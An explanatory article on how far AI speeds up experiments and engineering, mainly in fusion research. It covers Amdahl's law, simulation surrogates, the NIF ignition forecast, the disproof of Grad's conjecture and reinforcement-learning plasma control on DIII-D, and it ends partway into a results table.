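# How far AI speeds up physical experiments and engineering in science

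## From hypothesis to working machine, and how a speed-up is measured

AI-accelerated experimentation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to get from a scientific hypothesis to a tested result or a working machine faster. Researchers use it in fusion energy, hardware engineering, materials science, biology and drug development, and to operate large instruments such as particle accelerators. The software ranges from small models that predict a single physical quantity to large language models, which can read papers, write simulation code and propose experiments. In some laboratories, the software also directs robots.

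The practice predates today's language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it to Adam and Eve, two robotic systems from King's own group. Adam, which the group described in 2004 and 2009, worked on yeast genetics. It stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Eve, which followed in 2015, screened compounds as possible drugs and used each batch of results to choose which compounds to test next.

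AI can now do far more of the reasoning than Adam could, but a claim about the physical world still needs a physical test. Estimates of how much time AI saves differ enormously. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 acceleration figures from 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or very high, meaning above tenfold for physical tasks and above fiftyfold for cognitive ones. The gap is partly due to better systems and partly due to what each team timed and what baseline it used.

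### The research cycle

A research cycle is one pass through designing an experiment, preparing or building what it needs, running it and analysing the result. A chemist looking for a better battery material might choose a composition, mix and bake the powders, and examine the product with X-rays. An engineer might draw up a design, spend months machining the parts, and test them for a day on a test stand. Most projects take more than one cycle, and the result of each usually shapes the design of the next, so the cycles run one after another and their durations add up.

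At some point, researchers carry out validation, which means checking by measurement that a prediction, material, drug or machine is what its makers claim. Once analysis has turned raw readings into a result, validation establishes whether that result holds. This often requires a separate measurement or a repeat of the whole experiment.

AI is easiest to apply at the design stage. Researchers at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser fusion laboratory in California, gave a tool called the Multi-Agent Design Assistant a hand-drawn diagram of a fuel capsule and a request in ordinary language. The tool wrote the input files for a physics simulation and ran thousands of variations to arrive at a new design, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which operates the facility.

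Detailed simulations can be slow. One remedy is a surrogate, a machine-learning model trained to reproduce a simulation's output quickly. *Case Study* (2024) reports that in 2022 Wallace and colleagues trained surrogates to predict how radio waves heat the plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) in a fusion machine. The surrogates cut the computation from tens of minutes to a few milliseconds, making it more than a hundred thousand times faster. Researchers must first run the slow simulation many times to produce the training data. The surrogate's answers also do not match the simulation's exactly, and it inherits the simulation's errors about the real plasma.

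A digital twin is a computer model of one particular machine, updated with data from that machine. The white paper *MPEX AI Digital Twins* (2026) sets out plans for twins of MPEX, a device that exposes candidate materials to the plasma conditions of a fusion power plant. The team would train the models on the machine's measurements and on physics simulations, then use them to search for materials that suffer less damage. They would then test the best candidates in the physics simulations, in MPEX itself, or both.

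AI can help less with preparation and fabrication. Software can check a drawing or plan a machining path, but somebody still has to obtain, make and assemble the parts. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts this with software development, where an AI system can go through almost every stage, including testing, thousands of times without any physical work. Drugs and computer chips, by contrast, need physical tests.

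While an experiment is running, AI can adjust the controls of a machine or direct robots. In analysis, it mostly replaces work done at a computer. One AI agent in the review by Hebenstreit and colleagues took 5 minutes to identify which genes differed in activity between samples. Two specialist facilities quote 10 to 12 hours for the same job.

A self-driving laboratory connects these steps by having software choose the next experiment and automated equipment carry it out. King describes this as a loop: represent the current state of knowledge, select an experiment, translate it into instructions for the equipment, execute them, collect and analyse the data, update the model, and repeat. Each result can change which experiment comes next. An ordinary automated laboratory may process just as many samples, but it works through a list that people wrote beforehand.

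Few such laboratories run without help. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) describes five levels of autonomy and places only a few platforms at the fourth, where design, execution and analysis proceed with minimal human intervention. One of them is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. A jammed rack or a spilled sample there can halt the night's work until a graduate student, woken by an alert, logs in from bed and tries to fix it, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

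### Step speed-up, throughput and project speed-up

Step speed-up is how many times faster a single step of the cycle becomes. Project speed-up is how many times faster the whole project reaches its goal, in calendar time. The two can differ widely. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a cloud laboratory, a company that runs experiments for remote customers. The company claims to produce publication-quality data in 24 hours instead of three months, a step speed-up of 90. It also claims to cut the time to publication from 1.96 years to one year, a factor of two. Both figures rest on its internal data. Saving three months once would shorten 1.96 years by only about an eighth, so the claimed halving implies several rounds of experiments per paper or time saved elsewhere.

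Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time, and it can rise even if no single experiment gets faster. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, Scientific American reports, on plates with 1,536 wells each. The cells still need their usual time to grow and respond. This is an example of fixed time, which is set by physics, biology or procedure and which faster thinking does not shorten. Hebenstreit and colleagues treat fixed time as a constant in their model of a biomedical project.

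Extra throughput speeds up a project when the experiments do not depend on one another, as when a team screens a known list of compounds. It helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Gustafson's law, a result from computing, to draw a similar distinction: adding workers may do little to speed up a fixed problem but still let a team solve more routine problems in the same time.

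A speed-up is a ratio, so it also depends on which method is used for comparison. An automated chemistry system described in the review by Hebenstreit and colleagues handled 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. At half a day per experiment, one person working by hand would need 344 days, which makes the system about 40 times faster. The study's own estimates range from about 10 times faster than semi-automated methods to about 100 times faster than manual ones. A laboratory that already has good automation should expect a speed-up of about 10 times or less.

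The A-Lab's speed-up is also measured against a person. Scientific American puts its pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. Running equipment around the clock instead of 40 hours a week gives a fourfold speed-up even without AI.

Developers who want to test only the software that picks experiments often count experiments instead of days. Their acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the tested method needs. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists four common references: random picks, an evenly spaced grid, Latin hypercube sampling (random points that are forced to spread out), and choices by a human. Random picking is the most common because it is simple and converges predictably, though competent chemists don't choose experiments at random. If the software reaches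 a target in 50 experiments, an expert in 100 and random picking in 300, its acceleration factor is six relative to random picking but only two relative to the expert. Human baselines, however, take time to produce and vary with the person.

The measured speed-up also depends on when timing starts and stops. A protein-engineering project in the biomedical review took six months, including shipping delays, while conventional work takes six to twelve, so it was one to two times as fast. Its developers suggested two ways to shorten this, neither of which they had carried out. Better planning could cut the time to two months, and continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks, which would be 15 to 50 times faster.

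### Amdahl's law and a twelve-month example

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the benefit of speeding up one part of a computation depends on how much of the total time that part takes. The formula that carries Amdahl's name applies to any sequence of steps:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the steps AI accelerates, s is their step speed-up, and S is the speed-up of the whole sequence. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

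A hypothetical research cycle takes 12 months, with 2 months for design, 6 for fabrication, 3 for running the experiment and 1 for analysis. AI makes design and analysis ten times faster but doesn't change the other steps. Design and analysis take 3 of the 12 months, so the fraction of time affected is p = 0.25. With those steps sped up by a factor of s = 10, the overall speed-up is S = 1/(0.75 + 0.025) = 1.29, and the cycle takes 9.3 months. Even if design and analysis were instant, the cycle would take 9 months, a speed-up of 1.33.

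| Months | Before AI | Design and analysis 10 times faster | Design and analysis instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fabrication | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Running | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Analysis | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One cycle | 12 | 9.3 | 9 |
| Two cycles | 24 | 18.6 | 18 |
| Four cycles | 48 | 37.2 | 36 |

AI can also save time by making whole cycles unnecessary. Suppose the project needs four cycles, or 48 months. If better predictions rule out poor designs before anyone builds them, two cycles may be enough. The project then takes 24 months, a project speed-up of 2, even if no step gets faster. Adding the faster design and analysis cuts this to 18.6 months, a project speed-up of about 2.6. But if the quicker design work is careless and the project needs a fifth cycle, it takes 46.5 months, which loses nearly all the benefit of the faster steps.

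Halving fabrication time from 6 months to 3 would also shorten the cycle to 9 months, the same as making design and analysis instant. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives an example of faster laboratory work. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, announced a laboratory that could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, the company built its own animal-testing facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman credits the speed-up to these changes, not to the AI.

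The speed-up in practice depends on p, and most published values of p are guesses. Blekhman supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation take 5% of a project, so doing them 100 times faster would shorten the project by just under 5%. For hardware design, *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) assumes a 20% share and a 20-fold speed-up of that share, and calculates an overall speed-up of 1.235. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) estimates that AI can address perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, which would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 10. For commercial aviation, Duraisamy suggests 30% and a limit of about 1.4, because a new aircraft needs prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests and regulatory approval.

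Survey evidence is limited. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects averaged 72 months, and tasks that the study classes as cognitive took 73% of the time. Taken at face value, that puts the ceiling on the speed-up at 3.7, far above the 1.33 in the invented example. But the cognitive class includes ethics approval and publication, and much of the time these take is spent waiting. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review per round.

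The formula assumes that steps happen one after another, but *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that real workflows are not serial. Engineers order parts that take months to arrive while colleagues are still finishing the drawings, so time saved on the drawings may not shorten the project. The shares can also change, and Duraisamy allows that AI might cross a threshold after which the old proportions no longer apply.

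Laboratories can also move money between tasks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats Amdahl's law as one case of a broader model, in which overall progress is a weighted harmonic mean of the output of separate research tasks, so the weakest tasks dominate. Jones assumes that laboratories reallocate a fixed budget as technology changes. If machines account for a third of spending and become infinitely productive, progress speeds up 2.25 times. Amdahl's law with p = 1/3 gives only 1.5, and the other factor of 1.5 comes from spending the freed third of the budget on the remaining tasks. But much of that third pays for equipment and facilities that AI does not replace, such as particle accelerators, telescopes and buildings. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the speed-up falls to 1.44 times. Reallocation also helps only where more spending makes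 the work faster. A larger budget pays for more furnaces and technicians, but it doesn't make a cell culture grow faster, so the plain Amdahl figure is a safer guide for projects with a lot of fixed time.

### Fusion terms

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen, and releases energy. The fuel must be so hot that it becomes a plasma, in which electrons have separated from their atoms. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. According to the US Department of Energy, fusion scientists consider it the leading confinement concept for future power plants. In laser fusion, powerful lasers compress and heat a small pellet of fuel. A shot is one experimental run of a fusion machine. Q is the fusion energy produced divided by the heating energy put in. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, has a target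 Q of at least 10, with 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for 400 to 600 seconds. A higher Q would require a larger ring or a stronger magnetic field, and the ITER project cites expense as its reason for stopping at 10. For laser fusion, the corresponding ratio is target gain, the fusion energy divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. Neither ratio includes all the electricity a facility uses to run its lasers or magnets.

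NIF passed a target gain of 1 in December 2022 with a shot that released 3.15 megajoules, as Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first* reported. In April 2025 it reached 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13, which was still the record in March 2026. The 2025 shot used the same target design as an earlier shot that yielded 5 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the difference to a higher-quality target and improved laser delivery. These improvements were in fabrication and running, the two steps that AI did not affect in the twelve-month example.

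## Predicting fusion experiments before they are run

Full-scale fusion experiments are scarce. The National Ignition Facility fires about ten shots a year with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen used as fuel (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, 2023). Most researchers in magnetic fusion run their experiments at about ten leading facilities worldwide (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, 2026). Physicists therefore simulate a shot before they fire it. The most detailed simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer and many months without one, so physicists often simplify the physics to save time. AI can imitate these slow simulations much faster. It can also combine simulations with measurements from earlier shots to estimate the next one's outcome.

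### How researchers build a surrogate

The Livermore team that models NIF's shots built a surrogate for HYDRA, a code that simulates the collapse of the fuel capsule. NIF's lasers heat a small metal cylinder, and X-rays from the cylinder compress the capsule inside it. The team chose eight inputs to vary, including the timing of the shock waves, the lopsidedness of the X-rays and the amount of capsule material that mixes into the fuel. They ran the simulation about 30,000 times with different combinations of these inputs. These runs cover the possibilities thinly, since trying every combination of just four values per input would take 65,536 runs.

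Next, the team trained a neural network on the results. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it can reproduce the code's outputs from a run's inputs. The seven outputs included the number of neutrons released, the temperature of the fuel and the size of its hot centre. The usual test is to keep some runs out of training and compare the network's predictions for them with the code's results. If the differences are small enough, researchers can use the network as a surrogate for the code in work that needs many evaluations, such as searching for a better design.

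The Livermore team used its surrogate, a neural network trained on 30,000 simulations, to work out what had happened inside the capsule during past shots. This takes about a million evaluations, far too many to run with the original code, so the surrogate cut the number of simulations 33-fold. The reduction grows each time the team reuses the surrogate on another shot of the same design. Published speed-ups are usually much larger because they compare one answer from the network with one run of the code and leave out the training runs.

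A changed design needs a new surrogate, and the team may have as little as two weeks to make a prediction. They therefore use transfer learning, running a few dozen simulations of the new design at carefully chosen points and retraining the existing network on the results.

A surrogate may not be worth building for the many research questions that come up only once. Agnello, Brooks and colleagues note in *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy* (2026) that researchers have often found their answer by conventional means before the training set is ready. Griffin and colleagues describe further obstacles. Most scientists run a fusion code to settle a single narrow question, which doesn't produce the broad set of runs that training requires. There is no standard procedure for making such a set, and many codes have adjustable parameters that users tune partly by judgement.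 The work usually produces a paper and some software, which nobody maintains for use on a working machine.

### TORAX and the claimed speed-ups

At an ITER workshop in April 2026, Tom Gibbs of the chip company NVIDIA estimated that surrogates run between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times faster than conventional plasma simulations. The speedups of the radio-wave surrogates that Wallace and colleagues trained fall within this range. Agnello and colleagues cite a network that predicts how a plasma evolves about a million times faster than a conventional solver.

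These speed-ups apply to only one step, the calculation. Suppose a team spends two weeks simulating each shot, and the facility allows it one shot every five weeks. A millionfold speed-up removes nearly all of the two weeks, but the team still gets about ten shots a year because the facility's schedule hasn't changed. But the team can now compare thousands of candidate shots in the time it once needed to simulate one. If this lets it reach its goal in fewer shots, the project finishes sooner.

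TORAX, an open-source physics simulator that Google DeepMind released in 2024, is meant for this kind of comparison. It calculates how heat, electric current and matter move through the core of a tokamak plasma during a shot. Users can plug in surrogates for the slowest parts of the calculation, such as the turbulence, which largely determines how fast heat escapes, or the outer layer where plasma meets the wall.

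TORAX is also differentiable, meaning it can calculate how much the result would change with a small adjustment to a setting, such as the currents in the magnetic coils, the rate of fuel injection or the heating power. A search program can use this to move directly towards better settings instead of trying changes one by one.

The main industrial user is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a compact tokamak called SPARC. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes a plan to run millions of virtual experiments before SPARC is turned on. AI agents would search these simulations for ways to get the most fusion power from the machine within its limits. The partners also plan to check TORAX against records from older tokamaks and against more detailed simulations.

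Devon Battaglia, who manages physics operations at Commonwealth, says that TORAX "saved us countless hours" in setting up and running simulations. This is evidence that the design step is faster, but neither company gives a figure for the time saved. It also doesn't show how well the chosen settings will work in SPARC. Google has invested in Commonwealth, so neither company is an impartial source.

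### Inherited errors and the training range

Comparing a surrogate with held-back simulations measures only how well it copies the code that produced them. If a code overestimates the temperature of a plasma by 10%, and a surrogate reproduces the code to within 1%, the surrogate passes this test even though its temperatures are about 9% to 11% too high. Finding the code's own error requires a measurement from a real plasma.

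Such errors are common. Kelli Humbird, who leads the Livermore group that built the NIF model, told Gizmodo (*Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*) that simulations can't reliably predict all the physics of a shot, partly because programmers simplify the codes so that they take less computing power to run. Griffin and colleagues note that when a simulation and an experiment disagree, it is often unclear whether the theory, the simulation or the measurement is wrong. Some plasma properties have to be inferred from other readings.

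A surrogate can also fail where the code it imitates would have been right. Neighbouring training examples keep a network close to the correct answer when it interpolates between them, but nothing in the training makes it follow the physics outside their range. Agnello and colleagues warn that many models still give confident predictions there and may miss a change in the plasma's behaviour. This is a serious weakness in fusion, because researchers build new machines to reach conditions that the old ones could not.

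One remedy is to penalise a network during training whenever its answers break a known law, such as the conservation of energy. Another is to use a physics simulation for the main prediction and train the network only to correct it. A group at MIT used such a combination to predict the rampdown, when operators shut a plasma down, and needed only a few hundred shots for training. A third is to have an algorithm choose each new simulation to improve the surrogate as much as possible. All three can extend the range in which predictions are useful, but a prediction for an untried regime still needs to be tested there.

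### Exact solutions and Grad's conjecture

If physicists have an exact solution of a code's equations, they can check part of the code without an experiment by running it on the same problem and comparing the answers. For stellarators, ring-shaped machines whose magnetic field twists and changes shape around the ring, no such solutions were known until September 2026. Researchers found them while disproving a 1967 conjecture, with a great deal of help from AI.

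The equations describe a plasma at rest:

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p and ∇ · B = 0

Here B is the magnetic field and p is the pressure of the plasma. In the first equation, the magnetic force balances the outward push of the pressure at every point. The second means that field lines never begin or end. Together they imply that each field line stays on a surface of constant pressure. For good confinement, these surfaces should nest inside one another around the ring, with the highest pressure in the middle.

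An ideal tokamak looks the same from every angle around the ring, which reduces the problem to two dimensions, where physicists have many exact solutions. A stellarator lacks this symmetry. On some of its pressure surfaces, the field lines close on themselves after a whole number of turns, and a smooth solution has to meet an extra condition there. When the winding of the field varies from surface to surface, these special surfaces are packed arbitrarily close together, and the condition seemed to require the pressure to be flat. Harold Grad therefore conjectured that smooth solutions with varying pressure do not exist, apart from a few symmetric cases.

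Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*, disproved the conjecture. They began in July 2026 by setting up the problem and writing a detailed plan of the proof. Language models from OpenAI and Anthropic then filled in technical details, helped with calculations, and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The proof shows that suitable fields exist but gives no formula for them, and the field strength falls to zero along the centre line of the plasma.

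Later that September, Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, published explicit formulas, which a physicist can type into a computer. Landreman found them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro and confirmed the equations by hand. The first family of solutions comes from stretching a known symmetric field B₀, which has an unusually simple property:

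(B₀ · ∇)B₀ = −(x, y, 4z)

The left-hand side is the force due to tension in the field lines. Landreman stretches space by a factor of √(1 + ε) along x and √(1 − ε) along y, where ε is between 0 and 1, and stretches the field with it. The result is no longer symmetric around the ring. But the stretch multiplies each component of the tension and the matching coordinate by the same factor, so the property above still holds for the new field B. The tension is therefore still the gradient of −Q, where Q = (x² + y² + 4z²)/2. A standard identity then gives the whole magnetic force:

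(∇ × B) × B = (B · ∇)B − ∇(|B|²/2) = −∇(Q + |B|²/2)

Setting the pressure p equal to a constant minus (Q + |B|²/2) balances this force exactly. A second family, which takes more work to derive, has field lines whose winding varies from one surface to the next.

Work with Google's Gemini 4 followed in October. In *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*, Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) gave a small team of Gemini agents Landreman's paper and a list of its open questions. Both of Landreman's families look the same after half a turn about a horizontal axis. The agents proposed more general versions without this property, and promising candidates appeared within hours. These extended the counterexamples that had already disproved the 59-year-old conjecture in September, although Udinmwen (2026), in *'It's over, AI won'*, credited Gemini 4 Argon with disproving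 it in just a few hours. That time also covers only the search for candidates. The researchers afterwards ran several rounds of review, rederived every result themselves and rewrote the manuscript.

The new solutions are useful for testing software. Stellarator codes can halve the number of unknowns by assuming the half-turn symmetry. Testing the codes without this shortcut requires exact solutions that lack the symmetry, and Landreman's solutions had it. None of the early solutions repeated more than twice around the ring, whereas the field of Wendelstein 7-X, a large German stellarator, repeats five times. In November, *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (Issan, José and colleagues, 2026) presented solutions with any number of repeats, again found with Gemini 4.

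None of this brings a power plant noticeably closer. Engineers built Wendelstein 7-X and other stellarators before the conjecture was disproved, using codes that calculate approximate solutions. Landreman calls it reassuring to know that strongly asymmetric fields with perfect surfaces exist in principle. But an exact balance may be unstable, meaning that a small displacement of the plasma releases energy and so tends to grow. Issan and colleagues prove that all three of their November families are unstable. A working device needs a stable plasma that loses heat slowly, and coils that engineers can make. Researchers can use exact solutions to confirm that a code solves its equations correctly, but they need measurements to establish that the equations describe a real plasma well enough.

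### The Livermore ignition forecast

The Livermore team used measurements to correct for what its simulations left out. In August 2021, a NIF shot released 1.35 megajoules, about 70% of the laser energy. The laboratory then repeated the design several times, and the results varied widely because small flaws in the capsule or the laser pulse had large effects. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, these repeats let the team measure how much a design's performance varies from shot to shot.

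For each past shot, the team searched for values of the eight inputs that would make the surrogate reproduce the measurements. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that samples possible values and draws more often from those that fit the data well. Different combinations of flaws can lead to similar readings, so the method produces a range of plausible explanations for each shot. The team merged the ranges from all the shots into a single statistical description of NIF's imperfections, which Humbird, speaking to Gizmodo, called "a distribution of things that go wrong".

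The next design used 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, up from 1.9, and a slightly thicker capsule. To forecast it, the team retrained the surrogate for the new design and fed it many sets of flaws drawn from the distribution. The surrogate predicted a yield for each set, and the team took the share of yields above the laser energy as the probability of ignition. This method assumes that the new shots would have much the same flaws as the old ones. The whole project took more than 30 million processor-hours.

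The shot on 5 December 2022 achieved ignition, but accounts differ on the probability the model had given that outcome. Gizmodo reports 74%. In *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, the Science paper on the model, Spears, Brandon and colleagues (2025) give a probability above 70% and present it as a prediction made before the experiment. Earlier accounts give lower figures. Days after the shot, the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, put the forecast at "better than 50%", as FedScoop reported in *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. The abstract of a talk at Imperial College London puts the probability at around 50% one week before the shot. Kustowski and colleagues presented a figure of 48% in November 2023, compared with 7% for the August 2021 design.

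Humbird told Gizmodo that later changes to the physics in the model had raised its prediction from 50% to 70%. The 74% probably comes from a version revised after the shot, while the forecast before it was about 50%. The changes may well have improved the model, but a higher probability assigned after the event is weaker evidence of its predictive ability than a forecast.

Even if 74% had been the forecast, one success could not have confirmed it, because a success is only about 1.5 times as likely at 74% as at 50%. A failure would not have refuted it either, since the forecast allowed a 26% chance of one. The team would need many shots with that forecast to test its accuracy, and roughly three-quarters of them should succeed. If the true rate were 74%, it would take about 25 shots on average before the results were 20 times as likely under 74% as under 50%. At ten full-scale shots a year,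 that would take NIF two and a half years.

The success is better evidence that the new design improved on the old one, because an ignition chance of 48% makes success about seven times as likely as a chance of 7% does. The model also predicts the yield and several other measurements, so each shot tests it in more than one way. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the 2.05-megajoule laser agreed with the model's predictions. Those shots support the model more strongly than the single ignition shot does, though all the shots took place at one facility and used closely related designs.

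The improvement in the ignition design came from a laser upgrade and a thicker capsule. The forecast arrived about a week before the shot, too late to shape the design or shorten the wait for it. Any time saved would come from choosing later designs better. In one comparison, the team ran three untested designs through the model and got ignition probabilities of 74%, 83% and 93%. The middle half of predicted yields ran from 6.0 to 9.9 megajoules for the best design and from 1.9 to 8.6 for the worst. The upper ends of these ranges are similar, so a designer looking only at the best case would see little reason to prefer either design. The best design has a higher predicted chance of ignition because it tolerates NIF's usual flaws better. By Humbird's count, only a couple of dozen ignition attempts are possible each year, so avoiding even a few poor designs would save months.

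### The supply of fusion data

The same approach is harder to apply to tokamaks, because much of the experimental record is not ready for use. In a study published by Google DeepMind, Griffin and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about fusion data, mainly in magnetic confinement and focusing on the United Kingdom. The machines have produced enormous amounts of raw data, but researchers have to correct for faulty sensors and mark important events, such as the moment a plasma became unstable, before they can train a model on it. They therefore rely on small validated datasets, some with only a few hundred or a few thousand shots.

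These shots also cluster in familiar conditions, because a failed experiment wastes expensive machine time and scientists tend to propose experiments they expect to work. A model trained on some shots from a cluster and tested on others from the same cluster may score well and still fail on a new kind of shot. A fairer test uses shots from a later experimental campaign or a different machine. Griffin and colleagues propose a competition along these lines for predicting disruptions, the sudden losses of confinement that can damage a tokamak. It would include shots run to test the models on difficult cases.

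The largest untapped set of fusion data comes from the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in Oxfordshire that ran for 40 years and closed in 2023. Most of the data is raw and unvalidated, and scientists recorded many important details only in logbooks. A model trained without the logbooks might mistake the effects of an equipment fault for plasma behaviour. Releasing the data may also require agreement from all of JET's original partners across Europe. Griffin and colleagues recommend opening at least 30% of JET's experimental data by 2028, and think getting the partners to agree will be much harder than deciding what to release.

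Simon McIntosh of ITER describes using AI agents to trace old JET files and reconstruct how operators ran the machine, which he calls "data archaeology". Fusion researchers have also spent nearly 20 years developing a common data format so that software written for one tokamak can work on another. ITER plans to train a model on records from existing tokamaks and use it to simulate shots before its own experiments begin. McIntosh expects measurements from the first day of operation to improve the predictions for the second day.

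Some of the missing data does not exist in any archive. Agnello and colleagues point out that few facilities can produce neutrons with both the intensity and the energies expected in a fusion power plant. Researchers therefore have little evidence of how a plant's walls would degrade over years of use. Surrogates can speed up the simulations that compare candidate wall materials, but checking the simulations' predictions will require a suitable neutron source and long exposures.

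## Controlling the plasma in a working tokamak

Even a well-planned shot needs constant correction while it runs. Most tokamaks stretch the plasma vertically to improve its performance, but this makes it unstable. If the plasma drifts slightly up or down, magnetic forces push it further the same way. *Praxist* (2026) simulates a plasma modelled on the British tokamak MAST-U. Without control, its vertical drift grows at rates that match measurements from the real machine. Other instabilities also grow within milliseconds. Andy Rothstein, a Princeton researcher quoted in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026), says even a focused human operator needs seconds to respond.

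Control systems have therefore been automatic for decades. Much of the recent AI work uses DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Its standard system works out the plasma's boundary from magnetic sensors, compares it with the target shape and corrects the currents in 18 coils, 4,000 times a second. A separate loop corrects the vertical position 20,000 times a second. Both loops turn the error into a correction using simple formulas, which engineers have to tune for different plasma shapes.

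Tuning a tokamak's control loops can take repeated shots, and adjusting one loop often upsets another. In the ITER-scale simulations in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026), a higher plasma current raises the energy stored in the plasma but lowers the safety factor, a measure of how the field lines wind around the ring. To hold the stored energy and safety factor at their targets, a controller must adjust the current, the heating and the plasma's shape together.

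### Training a controller by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can produce a controller that handles several quantities at once. The controller, called a policy, is usually a small neural network. At each step of a simulated shot, it receives sensor readings and issues commands, and the training program calculates a reward that rises as the plasma gets closer to its target. Over thousands of simulated shots, the program adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Engineers then freeze the network and install it in the tokamak's control computer.

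In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Their trained policy controlled the magnetic coils directly from raw sensor readings and held the plasma in complex shapes. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since used reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D and three Chinese tokamaks.

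Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, used simulation to train the first magnetic controllers of this kind for DIII-D. Each took under 24 hours to train on a small computing cluster. The researchers varied the starting temperatures and coil currents between simulated shots and added noise to the sensor readings, which makes a controller less dependent on details that the simulator may get wrong. On DIII-D, the controllers issued a new command every 250 microseconds and reached their targets from the first shot without further tuning.

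In an early shot with more heating than the policy had trained for, the outer edge of the plasma moved much closer to the wall. The team changed how the simulations treated plasma pressure, and later controllers kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of the target. Each controller works with only one wiring arrangement of the coils, and DIII-D's operators may change that arrangement when they need a different plasma shape.

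A second group of experiments deals with tearing modes, instabilities in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, letting heat escape. In Freethink's *AI solves huge problem holding back fusion power*, Jaemin Seo, first author on a 2024 DIII-D study, calls them one of the major causes of disruptions. The team trained its model on records of past shots instead of a physics simulation. Nuclear Engineering International's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions* reported that the model could forecast tearing modes up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough for the controller to avoid them.

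The avoidance method had drawbacks, however. Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* that it reduced the power of the neutral beams, which heat the plasma with fast atoms, and used them to spin the plasma faster. Less beam power means less fusion energy, and the plasma in a large tokamak is hard to spin.

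### PACMAN on DIII-D

Most of these controllers were one-off demonstrations, and each team had to build its own connection to the machine. PACMAN, short for Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning, is a shared framework for installing and running them on DIII-D. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe a cycle with four blocks:

1. The input block collects the latest measurements, such as temperature, density and plasma shape, and checks them for errors. Warning signs include a temperature that is not above zero, data that is too old, and a shape calculation that has not converged.
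2. The model block turns the measurements into predictions or estimates, such as the probability of a tearing mode. It can hold several models, which run independently of one another.
3. The controller block turns these outputs into requests, such as more beam power or a new aim for a gyrotron, a device that heats the plasma with microwaves.
4. The output block resolves conflicts and sends the commands. If two controllers make conflicting requests, it sends neither and alerts the operators. It also keeps every command between a fixed minimum and maximum.

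If an essential sensor fails, the models and controllers that depend on it do not run in that cycle. This prevents commands based on false readings, but Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad command. A later version could start a controlled shutdown instead.

PACMAN's designers aimed for a cycle of 5 to 50 milliseconds, and a typical one takes about 20. That is too slow to stop a vertical runaway, which can end a shot in under a millisecond, so PACMAN works alongside DIII-D's faster control loops. The software that converts most of the neural networks for use on DIII-D also limits each converted file to about 3 megabytes, so a large model would not fit even if it ran fast enough.

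The team reports five experiments:

| Aim | Hardware adjusted | Model's computing time | Shots reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
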